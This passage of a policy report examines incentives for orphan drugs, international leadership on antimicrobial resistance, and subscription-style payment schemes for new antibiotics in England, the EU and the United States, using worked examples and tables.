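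People who study the Act disagree about which incentive matters most. Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026) calls exclusivity perhaps the most sought after. In *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?* (2006), the economist Wesley Yin regarded the tax credit as the main incentive and left exclusivity out of the model, because most orphan drugs have patents, which usually give broader protection. The answer depends on the drug, since seven years of exclusivity add nothing if the patent has ten years left but may be decisive if there is no patent.

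Since 2012, companies have also been able to earn a priority review voucher by developing a treatment for a rare childhood disease. According to Global Genes' *Trump Signs Legislation to Reauthorize PRV Program* (2026), the drug has to qualify for priority review itself and contain an active ingredient that hasn't been approved before. The company can sell the voucher or use it to get a faster review of another drug.

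### A worked example

Suppose that trials of an unpatented drug would cost $80 million and have a 25% chance of success. If the drug succeeded, the company would make a profit of $2,000 a year from each of 20,000 patients, or $40 million a year. Without exclusivity, rivals would start selling copies after three years and the profit would disappear. The company would therefore have a 25% chance of earning $120 million, which is worth $30 million on average. After paying for the trials, it should expect to lose $50 million.

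Seven years of exclusivity raise the average income to $70 million, and a 50% credit lowers the cost of the trials to $40 million. The number of patients at which the company breaks even is

N = K(1 − c) / (p · m · T)

where K is the cost of the trials, c the rate of the credit, p the chance of success, m the yearly profit per patient and T the number of years without copies.

| Incentives | Expected gain or loss with 20,000 patients | Patients needed to break even |
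|---|---|---|
| None | −$50 million | 53,300 |
| 50% credit only | −$10 million | 26,700 |
| Exclusivity only | −$10 million | 22,900 |
| Exclusivity and 50% credit | +$30 million | 11,400 |
| Exclusivity and 25% credit | +$10 million | 17,100 |

The drug is worth developing only with both incentives. The cut from 50% to 25% costs this company $20 million and would have stopped the project if there had been 15,000 patients.

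A drug for a disease with 5,000 patients is unprofitable in every row of the table. With exclusivity and the 25% credit, the company would expect to lose $42.5 million. It could break even by raising its yearly profit per patient from $2,000 to about $6,900, which is one reason drugs for the rarest diseases are so expensive. If the disease affected children and the company could sell a voucher for $200 million, the voucher would add $50 million to the expected return, turning the loss into a gain of $7.5 million. Because a voucher's value does not depend on how many people have the disease, it is most useful for the rarest diseases, where the other incentives are weakest.

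### What changed after 1983

In the decade before the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, companies brought only ten drugs for rare diseases to the American market. The FDA had approved 49 orphan products by 1990 and 232 by 2002, according to its historian, Swann, in *The Story Behind the Orphan Drug Act*. In November 2023, the National Press Foundation reported more than 800 approved uses in *Over 800 Approved Orphan Indications Since the 1983 Orphan Drug Act Passage*. But *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* counted 814 approvals from 2011 to 2023 alone, so the total since 1983, counting every new use of every drug, is probably well above 1,000.

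Most rare diseases still have no treatment. ACLS's *Incentives for Pharmaceutical Innovation and Associated Welfare Implications* puts the number at more than 6,000, and patient groups usually quote a share of about 95%. The number of approvals can grow without any of these diseases gaining a treatment, because several drugs may treat the same disease and one drug may be approved for several uses.

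The counts also do not show how many of the drugs exist because of the Act, since biotechnology was advancing at the same time. Yin tried to separate the two effects by comparing trials for diseases just rare enough to qualify under the Act with trials for uncommon diseases that did not qualify. If better science alone had caused the growth, trials should have increased for both groups. Yin estimated that the Act raised the annual number of new trials by 68% for rare diseases that doctors had long recognised.

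The increase lasted for the more common of these diseases. For the rarest, it was limited to the years just after 1983, when companies were probably finishing drugs they had already found and put aside. The published version of the study, *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin, 2008), points out that a tax credit lowers a company's costs but doesn't raise its revenue, so it has less effect when a drug would earn little.

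Matheny (2013), in *The economics of pharmaceutical development*, found no significant jump in prescriptions at the point where diseases become rare enough to qualify. This does not necessarily contradict Yin, who counted trials. Many trials fail, and a company developing a drug for a slightly too common disease can try to qualify for a smaller part of that disease, which would blur any jump at the limit.

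Some evidence suggests that the new drugs saved lives. The economist Frank Lichtenberg, whose work the Pacific Research Institute (2017) quotes, found that deaths from rare and other diseases grew at the same rate from 1979 to 1984, but deaths from rare diseases then grew more slowly for five years. He estimated that 216 orphan drugs would eventually prevent about 108,000 deaths. His estimate is less secure than Yin's because other improvements in the care of rare diseases could also have reduced deaths.

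### Prices, split diseases and bestsellers

In September 2026, Ultragenyx set a price of $3.95 million for Fayuvi, the first treatment for children with Sanfilippo syndrome type A, a fatal disease (Adamou, 2026, *Ultragenyx sets $3.95m list price for fatal rare disease therapy*). Companies defend such prices by saying that a few patients must cover the whole cost of development, and that they give the drugs free to some people who cannot pay. The worked example supports the first point, but cost does not explain every price. In 1994 Genzyme replaced its drug for Gaucher's disease, an inherited disorder, with a version that was much cheaper to make, but charged the same price.

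Companies can also qualify for orphan status by splitting a common disease into several rare ones. A competitor accused the biotechnology company Amgen of "salami slicing" when it obtained orphan status for one use of its anaemia drug, even though the drug had other known uses. Narrower categories may also reflect better medicine, however, since patients with the same disease can respond to different drugs.

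Yin tested this reply. If companies were splitting diseases to find better-targeted drugs, they should have split rare diseases as well, but they seldom did. When a disease affected slightly more than 200,000 people, they ran many more trials for parts of it. Doctors also prescribed the resulting drugs far more often than the number of eligible patients would suggest. Yin concluded that about a quarter of the trials the Act generated were for artificially split diseases. That is substantial waste, but the other three-quarters or so were for diseases that had not been artificially split.

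Some orphan drugs became bestsellers that might have reached the market without the Act. Genentech and Eli Lilly began work on human growth hormone in the late 1970s and applied for orphan status only after Congress opened exclusivity to patentable drugs in 1985. Meyers told Congress in 1990 that this abused the Act she had fought for. Genentech replied that it had met a real need with a cheaper product, and one congressman saw nothing wrong with making a profit under the Act. A drug for a type of pneumonia qualified when few people had AIDS. The epidemic then created a large market, but exclusivity kept cheaper versions out.

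Congress passed a bill in 1990 to withdraw orphan status from any drug whose patient population grew beyond 200,000, but President George H. W. Bush blocked it. A bill to cap each drug's protected sales at $200 million failed soon afterwards. Patient groups disagreed about the cap. Meyers supported it, while the head of the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation argued that patients needed the biotechnology companies and that the Act was working.

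The share of new drugs that treat rare diseases rose from 5% in the late 1980s to 43% in 2023, according to a study by a researcher named Tu, reported in Medical Xpress (2023). Tu asks why companies should keep the incentives when these drugs earn them as much as others do. The industry-funded National Pharmaceutical Council's *Continuing Innovation for Rare Conditions Under the Orphan Drug Act* replies that cutting the incentives could deprive patients with the rarest diseases of important treatments. A sales cap would address much of Tu's objection without harming those patients, because drugs for the rarest diseases would seldom reach it unless their prices were very high. But it would remove some of the large profits that attract investors to a field where most projects fail.

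### Europe follows

Britain first tried a different approach. In the 1970s J. M. Walshe, a doctor in Cambridge, had an effective drug for Wilson's disease, a rare inherited disorder, but no company would make it. The health department obtained the certificate for clinical trials itself and worked with a chemical company to produce the drug. In 1985 the chair of Britain's Medicines Commission said she did not want the word "orphan" in any British statute. Direct government help worked for a drug that already existed, but it gave companies little reason to invent others. Mikami adds that European governments came to favour the American model partly because it had helped the country's biotechnology industry grow.

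The EU's own regulation came into force in January 2000. It covers serious diseases that affect no more than 5 in 10,000 people, or about 225,000 people across the EU today, and gives each approved use ten years of exclusivity. Companies still bring many orphan drugs only to the United States. Of the 814 American approvals in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, 29% also had EU approval as orphan drugs, 38% had EU approval without orphan status, and 33% had no EU approval.

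### The law in 2026

Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, negotiates the prices of some drugs, but Congress had exempted drugs for a single rare disease. This gave companies a reason not to test such a drug against a second rare disease. In July 2025 Congress removed that reason by extending the exemption, from 2028, to drugs for several rare diseases, but it also gave up a way to lower prices.

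In February 2026 Congress limited exclusivity to a drug's approved use, as Wilson Sonsini's *Congress Reauthorizes the Rare Pediatric Disease Priority Review Voucher Program* explains. A federal appeals court had ruled in *Catalyst v. Becerra* that exclusivity covered the whole disease, even if the FDA had approved the drug for only some of the patients. Now, if one company has approval to treat adults, for example, the FDA can approve another company's version of the drug for children.

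The childhood-disease vouchers had lapsed at the end of 2024, and the same law revived them until September 2029. According to Fierce Pharma's *FDA's rare pediatric disease voucher program revived by 2026 government funding bill*, the FDA had awarded 63 of them for treatments covering 47 diseases. It is unclear how many of those treatments companies would have developed without the vouchers. Congress has ordered its audit office to study whether the vouchers work, according to the law firm Akin.

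On November 25, 2026, the European Parliament approved a broader reform of medicines law that includes a separate reward for new antibiotics. EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) reports that the reform enters into force on December 23, 2026, and most of it will apply from December 2028. CMS's *How the EU Pharma Package will reshape orphan drug regulation* and Hogan Lovells' *Orphan market exclusivity under the EU pharma law package* (2026) describe the orphan drug provisions as they stood before the final vote.

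| | United States | EU, 2000 regulation | EU, new package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual exclusivity | 7 years | 10 years | 9 years |
| First treatment for a disease, with a clear medical benefit | 7 years | 10 years | 11 years |
| Same drug approved for another rare disease | A separate 7 years | A separate 10 years | 1 extra year, at most twice |
| When regulators can accept a rival's application in the EU | – | After exclusivity ends | 2 years before it ends |

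The EU has shifted the reward towards drugs for diseases that have no treatment and away from drugs approved for one rare use after another. It has also addressed access, which the American Act did not. A member state will be able to ask a company to supply its patients, and a company that refuses will lose any extra years of exclusivity in that country. *Discordance in orphan drug approvals* found that exclusivity was not the main factor in whether companies launched drugs in Europe, and argues that the reform is therefore unlikely to bring many more drugs to patients there.

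## Who leads on antimicrobial resistance?

Four international organisations share the lead on antimicrobial resistance. Drug-resistant infections depend on what doctors, patients, farmers, drug factories and sewage works do in every country, and no agency has power over all of them. By contrast, Congress could put one agency in charge of drugs for rare diseases because it mainly wanted to change what drug companies did. Nearly every government now has a national plan for antimicrobial resistance, but few have the money to carry it out.

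Antimicrobials are medicines that kill microbes or stop them from multiplying. The best known are antibiotics, which act on bacteria. A course of antibiotics kills the vulnerable bacteria, but any that can withstand the drug survive, multiply and may spread to other people. Even a correct prescription therefore gives resistant bacteria a small advantage.

According to the World Health Organization (WHO) *Draft updated global action plan on antimicrobial resistance 2026–2036* (2026), resistant bacteria directly caused an estimated 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played some part in 4.7 million. The lower figure counts people who would probably have lived if the usual drugs had worked against their infection. The higher one also includes people whose infection might have killed them anyway.

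### Several problems with different owners

Weldon and colleagues identify nine collective action problems in antimicrobial resistance. They think these need different solutions, so the common description of resistance as a single problem of overuse leads to poor policy.

Overuse of antibiotics is a commons dilemma, because each use leaves the drugs slightly less effective for everybody else. Suppose two neighbouring farms each gain 3 if both use antibiotics sparingly. If only one uses them freely, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. If both use them freely, each gains 1. Each farm gains more by using the drugs freely, whatever its neighbour does, so both end up with 1 instead of 3. Somebody with authority over both farms has to limit use. An agriculture ministry usually does this for livestock, and a health ministry or medical regulator does it for prescriptions.

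Too little use is also a problem. By one estimate cited by Weldon and colleagues, 5.7 million people a year die of infections that existing drugs could treat, more than four times as many as resistance killed directly in 2019. Lack of access also increases resistance, since untreated infections spread and people who cannot afford a full course may take too small a dose. A ministry that only made antibiotics harder to buy could reduce overuse in its cities but increase deaths in its villages. For this reason, the British government chose the slogan "access not excess" for its international campaign, according to Civil Service Quarterly's *Building an international coalition to combat antimicrobial resistance* (2017).

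Developing a new drug is a volunteer's dilemma. If a drug is worth 5 to each of two countries and either could pay 1 to develop it, the one that pays gains 4 and the other gains 5. Each would rather pay than go without the drug, but has a reason to wait for the other. Regulators approved only 12 new antibiotics between 2017 and 2021, and ten of those belonged to classes that some bacteria could already resist.

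| Problem | Type | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Overuse in medicine and farming | Commons dilemma | Governments that can restrict prescribing and farm use |
| Lack of access to drugs and tests | Weakest link | Richer countries and drug companies, where patients cannot pay |
| Countries that cannot track resistance | Weakest link | Funders of laboratories and training |
| Countries that track it in incompatible ways | Coordination | A body that sets standards |
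| Too few new drugs and tests | Volunteer's dilemma | A few countries or companies willing to pay |
| Poor infection prevention | Weakest link | Hospitals and water authorities, with outside money where necessary |

Coordination is hard even though all countries benefit if they record resistance in the same way, because some would have to replace their existing methods. A country that pays to switch gains little unless others switch too, so Weldon and colleagues think agreeing on a standard may also require money and trust.

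### From a British review to four lead organisations

In 2014 the British prime minister, David Cameron, asked the economist Jim O'Neill to lead a review of drug resistance. O'Neill's final report, in 2016, warned that by 2050 resistance could be killing 10 million people a year and have cost the world economy $100 trillion. The death estimate now looks high. WHO currently warns of up to 39 million deaths by 2050, or an average of roughly 1.5 million a year, although O'Neill's figure also included HIV and malaria and was for 2050 alone. The review helped to make resistance a matter for finance ministers as well as doctors. But O'Neill could only make recommendations, and the review closed once it had published them.

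The British government could do more itself. It set up a group of officials from several departments, including the Treasury and those for health, farming and aid. The Foreign Office chaired the group, which pressed other governments to act.

In 2015, WHO's member states adopted the first global action plan on resistance, which asked every country to write a national plan. This gave WHO a mandate mainly for human health, and it shared the work with the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH). *Comprehensive Review Briefing* (2022) criticised the arrangement for failing to raise enough money or make anyone accountable, and reported that the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) was still not an equal partner as of January 2022. UNEP became the fourth partner that year. The four organisations leading on resistance are called "UN agencies", but WOAH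 is not a UN body.

The four organisations have a joint secretariat, but each answers to its own governing body. They can set standards, collect data and advise governments, but they cannot force a country to ban a farm drug or to pay for a laboratory. In 2019 they gained a trust fund that helps countries carry out their plans. The Global Leaders Group, formed in 2020, is made up of politicians and other prominent people who press governments to act.

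Governments have also held conferences about every two years to make promises. According to *From dialogue to progress* (2026) by ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, some states were calling for a binding treaty by the second conference, in 2019. They did not get one, but at the third, in Oman in 2022, 47 countries backed the first global targets with deadlines for antimicrobial use in people and animals.

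### The 2024 declaration and what followed

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly approved a political declaration on antimicrobial resistance. Governments promised to cut deaths associated with resistant bacteria by 10% by 2030. They also aimed for at least 60% of countries to have funded national plans by then, with $100 million to help get them started, according to Ashenews' *World leaders pledge to reduce antimicrobial resistance deaths*.

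If $100 million were split equally among the countries that now have plans, each would get less than $600,000. One speaker at the meeting called the sum "very, very modest", according to Health Policy Watch's *UN High Level Meeting approves milestone commitment to reduce deaths*. The money was meant to attract other funds rather than pay for whole plans, but the declaration did not oblige anyone to provide those funds either.

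Governments also asked the four organisations to set up an independent evidence panel by 2025, which an international group had recommended in 2019. In April 2025 nobody had settled how the panel would work or who would pay for it, according to *Understanding different stakeholders priorities for an independent panel on evidence for action* (2025). The organisations launched it in Abuja, Nigeria, on December 7, 2026, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Its job is to help governments produce and use scientific evidence from every sector, so it could fill gaps in information but has no power over anyone's decisions.

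The second global action plan covers 2026 to 2036 and gives more attention to the environment. By July 2026 the governing bodies of WHO and WOAH had adopted it, but FAO and UNEP were still considering it, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Turning Global Commitments into One Health Action*. WHO's draft advises each country to coordinate its response at the level of the head of state or a senior minister. It encourages governments to set measurable targets but includes no penalty for those that do not.

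| Leader or agreement | Mandate | Money | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill Review, 2014–2016 | Investigate and recommend | Its own costs only | None |
| First action plan, 2015 | Guide national plans | Mostly national budgets | Advice |
| Four organisations | Lead on people, animals, food and the environment | Their own budgets and a trust fund | Standards and advice, without enforcement |
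| Global Leaders Group, 2020 | Press governments to act | No funds for national plans | Persuasion |
| UN declaration, 2024 | Set targets for 2030 | A $100 million target | A political promise |
| Evidence panel, 2026 | Assemble evidence for governments | Undecided in April 2025 | Advice |
| Second action plan, 2026–2036 | Guide new national plans | National budgets, with help from donors | Advice |

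### More plans than money

Shared leadership has produced many national plans on antimicrobial resistance, but few are fully funded and implemented. WHO's *More countries have antimicrobial resistance plans but patients still lack testing* (2026) reports that 173 countries say they have developed a plan, up from 79 in 2017, but only 22% of countries say they have both the necessary funding and full implementation. According to WHO's draft action plan, only 10% had set aside money for their plans in their own budgets in 2024. Both figures are far below the 60% target for 2030. Governments report on themselves, so the true position may be worse.

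In the survey, only 36% of countries say they have a national reference laboratory equipped to test for the selected resistant bacteria and fungi, and just over half have systems to monitor antibiotic use and resistance. The missing money would pay for these laboratories and systems, without which a country cannot know whether its plan is working. Poirier (2026) argues in *The need for measurable targets in national action plans on antimicrobial resistance* that many plans would be hard to judge even with good data, because they contain no measurable targets.

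Aid cuts since 2025 have made the shortage worse. That year Britain decided to end the Fleming Fund, which had helped poorer countries build laboratories and track resistance. Tracking resistance is a weakest-link task, so Britain loses some of its own protection when resistant infections spread unnoticed elsewhere. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) describes the lead UN institutions as struggling with budget cuts and questions over their leadership. The Global Leaders Group on AMR had only an interim chair in April 2026, according to its *Summary note for the Information session* (2026).

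Some countries now fund work on antimicrobial resistance themselves. Health Policy Watch's *Update Planned for 10-Year-Old Global Antimicrobial Resistance Plan* reports that Nigeria has a dedicated line for it in the national budget. Antimicrobial use in animals fell 5% worldwide between 2020 and 2022, according to WHO's draft, and 157 countries have contributed to WOAH's database on such use. Environmental monitoring remains limited.

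### The British record

Britain met only one of the five domestic targets on antimicrobial resistance that it set in 2019, according to Nursing in Practice's *Government progress on antimicrobial resistance limited, warns NAO*, which reports the National Audit Office's findings. Britain should be a favourable case, since it helped start the international campaign and spent about £567 million on its own resistance programmes over the four years to March 2024. The target it met, a year late, was to reduce antibiotic use in food-producing animals. The government also aimed to cut drug-resistant infections in people by 10%, but they rose by 13% from 2018.

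The next plan, for 2024 to 2029, has less ambitious targets. In *Antimicrobial resistance* (2025), Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which scrutinises government spending, doubted that these targets would do enough and criticised the government for giving too little information about its progress. Resistance was still getting worse in 2025, with more than 400 resistant infections a week, according to the UK Health Security Agency's *Over 400 antibiotic-resistant infections each week in 2025* (2026).

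On December 4, 2026, the government published its progress report on the plan's second year. According to Marshall's *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027* (2026), the government acknowledged that the plan was not yet having the expected impact, despite some improvement in prescribing. Responsibility is divided even within the UK. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK 5-year action plan for AMR* (2026) lists six publishers for the report: two departments in London, two in Northern Ireland, and the Scottish and Welsh governments.

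In *The UK's antimicrobial resistance response faces substantial barriers*, Fady, Bennett and Singer (2025) blame the way the British government organises its work. Several departments and agencies handle parts of the resistance problem, whereas climate change has its own department and cabinet minister. Rishi Sunak's government gave the subject to the minister for women's health and mental health. Keir Starmer's gave it to the minister for public health, whose many other duties included obesity, tobacco and cancer prevention. Eight people had held the more senior post of health secretary in seven years, and none had a medical background.

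Officials also change jobs often, spending an average of two years in a post, partly because moving is the main way to get a pay rise. Few of those who start work on a five-year plan will still be there to account for its results. The government originally encouraged these moves to keep officials from growing too close to the industries they dealt with. Thompson saw this conflict between an overseer's independence and inside knowledge, and Fady and colleagues think Britain has given up too much knowledge. They want a dedicated minister, perhaps in the Cabinet Office, with a unit of specialist staff drawn from several departments.

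Their case is plausible, but they do not compare Britain with countries where officials stay longer, and the same civil service met the target for farm animals. Other European countries are struggling too, under many different systems of government. Human antibiotic use across the EU and its close neighbours has fallen by 5% since 2019, against a target of 20% by 2030, according to CIDRAP's *European officials call for 'swift and sustained' action on antimicrobial resistance*. Bloodstream infections with one especially dangerous resistant bacterium have risen by 72%. A British minister for resistance might improve coordination, but would face many of the difficulties other governments face.

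### Does the problem need a single leader?

There is a good case for dividing the lead. A health agency knows little about running a fish farm or a sewage works and has no authority over either. The World Organisation for Animal Health already works with national veterinary services, which probably makes it easier to collect data on animals. Even Fady and colleagues, who want one minister in charge, object to putting that minister in the health department because that would limit the role of the departments for farming and foreign affairs. Progress on animals, worldwide and in Britain, suggests that a specialised body can do its part without controlling the rest.

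The argument against shared leadership is that nobody has to answer for the overall result. If deaths do not fall by 10% by 2030, WHO can blame farms, FAO can blame hospitals, and all four organisations can blame governments that did not pay. Each government can blame resistant infections from abroad. The evidence panel was launched seven years after it was recommended, which shows how long a task can take when several bodies share it and none suffers for the delay.

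The record supports this criticism but does not show that a single agency would have done better. Even in sole charge, WHO could not have funded the missing laboratories or restricted farm drugs. *A policy brief for Member States strengthening global health architecture reform*, published by GARDP, a non-profit that develops antibiotics, attributes the difficulties of global health bodies less to missing functions than to overload, fragmented mandates, limited funding and weak governance. Merging the four organisations' work would address the fragmentation but not raise any money.

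It may be easier to hold the existing leaders accountable for their own parts. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that the British Society for Antimicrobial Chemotherapy wants a named minister, and an independent body to oversee Britain's plan and report on it every year. Negotiators put a mechanism for tracking international promises into a draft agreement for the Abuja conference, according to ReAct's *Abuja meeting postponed*. Such a mechanism could show which governments had broken their promises, but it could not enforce those promises.

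## How can companies be paid for antibiotics that should rarely be used?

Health services want to save a new antibiotic for patients whom older drugs cannot cure, but a company normally earns money only when doctors prescribe its drug. England has responded by paying a fixed yearly fee for access to two antibiotics, and the EU adopted two schemes of its own in November 2026. No single country pays enough to make a new drug worth developing, so the schemes depend on other countries paying too.

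### Why careful use leads to poor sales

A reserve antibiotic protects people even when it isn't being used, much as a fire engine protects a town on days without fires. Suppose a company charges $5,000 for a course of a new antibiotic that costs $500 to make. It also spends $20 million a year keeping the factory ready, monitoring safety and dealing with regulators. Instead of paying for each course, a health service could pay the company $45 million a year for as many courses as doctors need.

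| Courses used in a year | Company's result when it sells by the course | Company's result with a fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$20 million | +$25 million |
| 1,000 | −$15.5 million | +$24.5 million |
| 5,000 | +$2.5 million | +$22.5 million |
| 10,000 | +$25 million | +$20 million |

A company paid for each course of treatment needs about 4,400 patients a year to cover its running costs. If only 1,000 patients need the drug, the company has to persuade doctors to give it to others or lose money. With a fixed fee, it makes a profit at every level of use in the table and gains nothing from extra prescriptions. Paying a developer a sum that does not depend on the quantity sold is called delinkage. The company does slightly better when use is low, so the contract also has to prevent it from saving money by making too little of the drug.

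Longer exclusivity, the main reward for orphan drugs, does not solve this problem. In 2012 the US Congress gave certain new antibiotics five extra years of protection from copies, but a company that loses $15.5 million a year gains little from the extension. The maker of an orphan drug can often charge each patient a very high price because there is no other treatment, but a new antibiotic usually competes with old, cheap ones that still work for most people.

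### Achaogen, Iterum and Merck

In 2018 the FDA approved plazomicin, an antibiotic for complicated urinary tract infections. Its developer, Achaogen, had raised almost $800 million from public and private investors. The company charged $4,955 for a course of treatment, while older alternatives cost $21 to $56 a day. It sold only $0.8 million worth of the drug that year, or roughly 160 courses, and went bankrupt in 2019.

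Plazomicin would have struggled even if sales had gone to plan. A 2014 forecast put American sales at $63 million a year, and at that rate Achaogen would have needed more than 12 years to take in $800 million, before subtracting any costs. Part of the problem was the drug itself, which the FDA did not approve for one important group of highly resistant infections and which critics thought added little to existing treatments.

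Other companies have failed in the same way. Iterum Therapeutics announced in spring 2026 that it would close, seven months after it began selling a newly approved antibiotic. Henry Skinner, who runs the AMR Action Fund, describes this closure in CIDRAP's *We must address the market challenges behind microbiome-sparing antibiotics*. He adds that only 0.6% of the roughly $26 billion invested in venture-backed biotechnology companies in 2024 went to companies developing antibacterial drugs.

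Large companies leave too. In 2026 Merck said it would stop making and selling Recarbrio, an antibiotic for resistant infections, in the United States. According to CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic from US market*, the company attributed the decision to a product review and said it had nothing to do with safety or quality. Skinner saw another market failure, and noted that Merck had done the long and costly work of getting the drug approved for children. Brad Spellberg, the chief medical officer of a Los Angeles hospital, thought the drug was too similar to its rivals and "was never going to be used". Both may be right, because the market pays little both for useful reserve drugs and for drugs that add nothing. A fixed fee is worthwhile only for the useful ones, so any scheme needs a way to tell them apart before it pays.

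### Push funding

Three organisations provide most of the dedicated international support for developing antibiotics before they reach the market. CARB-X gives grants and advice to companies at an early stage. GARDP, which WHO helped found, works on later trials and on getting drugs to poorer countries. The AMR Action Fund buys stakes in small companies whose drugs are already in trials.

| | Started | Who pays | Amount |
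|---|---|---|---|
| CARB-X | 2016 | Mainly the US government and Wellcome, a British health foundation | $200 million and $155 million by 2023 |
| GARDP | 2016 | Mainly Germany | €116.8 million by 2023, about 60% of its total |
| AMR Action Fund | 2020 | Mainly drug companies, with some European public money | About $1 billion |

GARDP has the clearest results for patients so far. It ran the main trial of zoliflodacin, a new treatment for gonorrhoea that the FDA approved in December 2025. In 2022 it reached an agreement with the Japanese company Shionogi to let other manufacturers supply cefiderocol, a reserve antibiotic, in 135 countries. CARB-X supports drugs so early that even the successful ones need years of further trials. The AMR Action Fund aims to bring two to four new antibiotics to market by 2030.

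Push funding can get a drug approved but cannot keep it on sale. In the worked example, a grant that covered all the research costs would still leave the company losing $15.5 million a year with 1,000 patients. Achaogen had received substantial public money, mostly from American biosecurity agencies, but it failed after its drug was approved, when push funding runs out.

### The English pilot

England was the first country to pay for antibiotics according to their value to the health service instead of the quantity used. NHS England, which runs the health service, chose cefiderocol and Pfizer's ceftazidime–avibactam in December 2020. The contracts began in July 2022 and ran for three years, with an option to extend to ten. NHS England told bidders in its *Procurement FAQs* (2020) that the yearly payment would stay the same whether doctors used a lot of the drug or almost none.

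Hospitals still buy the drugs at an agreed price, and NHS England subtracts their spending from what it owes the company. If the yearly fee is £10 million and hospitals spend £2 million, NHS England pays the other £8 million. The hospital price doesn't change the company's total, but hospital doctors may use the drug carelessly if the price is too low or withhold it from patients who need it if the price is too high.

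The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth their cost, assessed the two drugs. It measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year in full health. NICE normally counts benefits to the people who take a drug and sometimes to their carers. For the pilot, it also tried to count benefits to everybody else, according to its *Lessons learnt from the UK project to test new models*. A working reserve antibiotic can stop an infection from spreading, make surgery and chemotherapy safer, and provide insurance in case the usual drugs fail.

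Good data on these wider benefits did not exist, so academics built a model from published studies, expert opinion and laboratory tests of how well each drug slowed bacteria. *Recent advances in addressing the market failure of new antimicrobials* describes how a NICE committee then adjusted the results. The committee doubled the figures for both drugs because the model had probably counted too few patients. It added another 50% for cefiderocol and 20% for ceftazidime–avibactam to cover missing benefits.

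The yearly values below count 60% of the benefit, spread it over a ten-year contract and price each QALY at £20,000.

| | Cefiderocol | Ceftazidime–avibactam |
|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate over 20 years | 5,400 QALYs | 3,700 QALYs |
| Committee's estimate | 16,200 QALYs | 8,800 QALYs |
| Yearly value from the model alone | £6.5 million | £4.4 million |
| Yearly value after the adjustments | £19.4 million | £10.6 million |

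NHS England had already capped the payment at £10 million a year for each drug. Each drug's estimated value was below the cap before the committee's adjustments and above it afterwards, so whether the companies were overpaid or underpaid depends on expert judgement about benefits that nobody could measure. In the model, a drug's value also rose with the number of patients who used it, which makes the model poorly suited to antibiotics kept in reserve.

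The pilot showed that a health service could value antibiotics, agree contracts and pay a fixed fee. It could not show that such fees lead to new drugs, because companies had already developed both antibiotics in the pilot. At NICE's workshops in July and August 2022, companies said that sales had not changed dramatically under the new hospital price, but the contracts had started only that July. The national registry described in *The UK Antimicrobial Registry (UKAR)* may be a better source. It began collecting data on patients treated with new antibiotics in May 2023.

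Sweden tried a simpler scheme, which *Overcoming challenges in the economic evaluation of interventions to optimise antibiotic use* describes as partial delinkage. The state paid for several new antibiotics as hospitals used them, but guaranteed each company a minimum income. Companies told NICE that the Swedish scheme was much less work for them and accepted every eligible drug. Such a guarantee keeps a drug available in one country, but the company still earns more when it sells more.

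### The British scheme due in 2027

The assessments took so much work that NICE could not have repeated them for every new antibiotic. In the successor scheme, which covers all four UK nations, a panel of experts instead awards each drug points for how well it works and meets an unmet need, for its pharmacological advantages, and for its benefits to the health system. NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model* sets out the yearly payments for England.

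| Share of the maximum score | Yearly payment |
|---|---|
| 80% or more | £20 million |
| 70–79% | £15 million |
| 60–69% | £10 million |
| 50–59% | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No subscription |

A company has to guarantee supply, meet environmental standards in its factories and stop paying its sales staff according to how much of the drug they sell. The first contracts last three years, and the health service can extend them to a total of 15. It can also move a drug to a lower band or end the contract if the drug becomes less valuable. This protects taxpayers but weakens the incentive, because a company deciding whether to start a decade of research cannot count on 15 years of income.

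The scheme has a budget of £100 million a year, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded 'subscription model' for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m*. At England's rates, that would pay for five drugs in the top band or 20 in the lowest.

NHS England opened the first round in August 2024 and expected the process to take six to eight months from advertisement to signed contracts. A year later, the UK government expected to offer contracts in spring 2026 (*UK 2024 to 2029 antimicrobial resistance national action plan*, 2025). In June 2026 the health minister Sharon Hodgson told Parliament that the awards were likely in November and the contracts would begin in the first quarter of 2027 (Hodgson, 2026, *Antimicrobials*). The government's December progress report also gave 2027 as the start, according to Marshall. A small company with a single antibiotic might not survive two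 extra years of waiting, though a large one can.

### Why the United States has not followed

The PASTEUR Act would let the US government buy access to new antibiotics by subscription. Members of Congress first introduced it in 2020 but have still not passed it, as CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development* reports. The 2023 version would have provided $6 billion for contracts worth $750 million to $3 billion each, enough for two to eight drugs.

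The cost is probably one obstacle, since Congress would have to commit billions of dollars to drugs that doctors should rarely prescribe. Supporters can answer that resistant infections in hospital patients cost the American health system an estimated $5.7 billion a year, though a few new drugs would prevent only part of that, and mostly in later years.

Critics also object to the design. The aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières warns that a badly designed American subscription could draw limited supplies away from poorer countries and raise prices there. Prices might also rise for Americans whose treatment the federal government does not pay for. Spellberg's view of Recarbrio suggests that the government might also spend its money on drugs that barely differ from existing ones. It is unclear how much each objection has held the bill back.

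Congress has cheaper options, such as the Stop Superbugs Act, which two senators introduced in 2026. The act would help researchers find patients for antibiotic trials and run the trials faster. Like other push measures, it would reduce the cost of getting a drug approved, but it would not help a company that, like Achaogen, already has an approved drug.

### How a voucher moves the cost

The EU's reform of medicines law includes two ways to pay for antibiotics, one of which is a transferable exclusivity voucher. A company that develops a priority antibiotic receives the right to delay competition for a different drug. It can use this right on one of its own products or sell it to another company.

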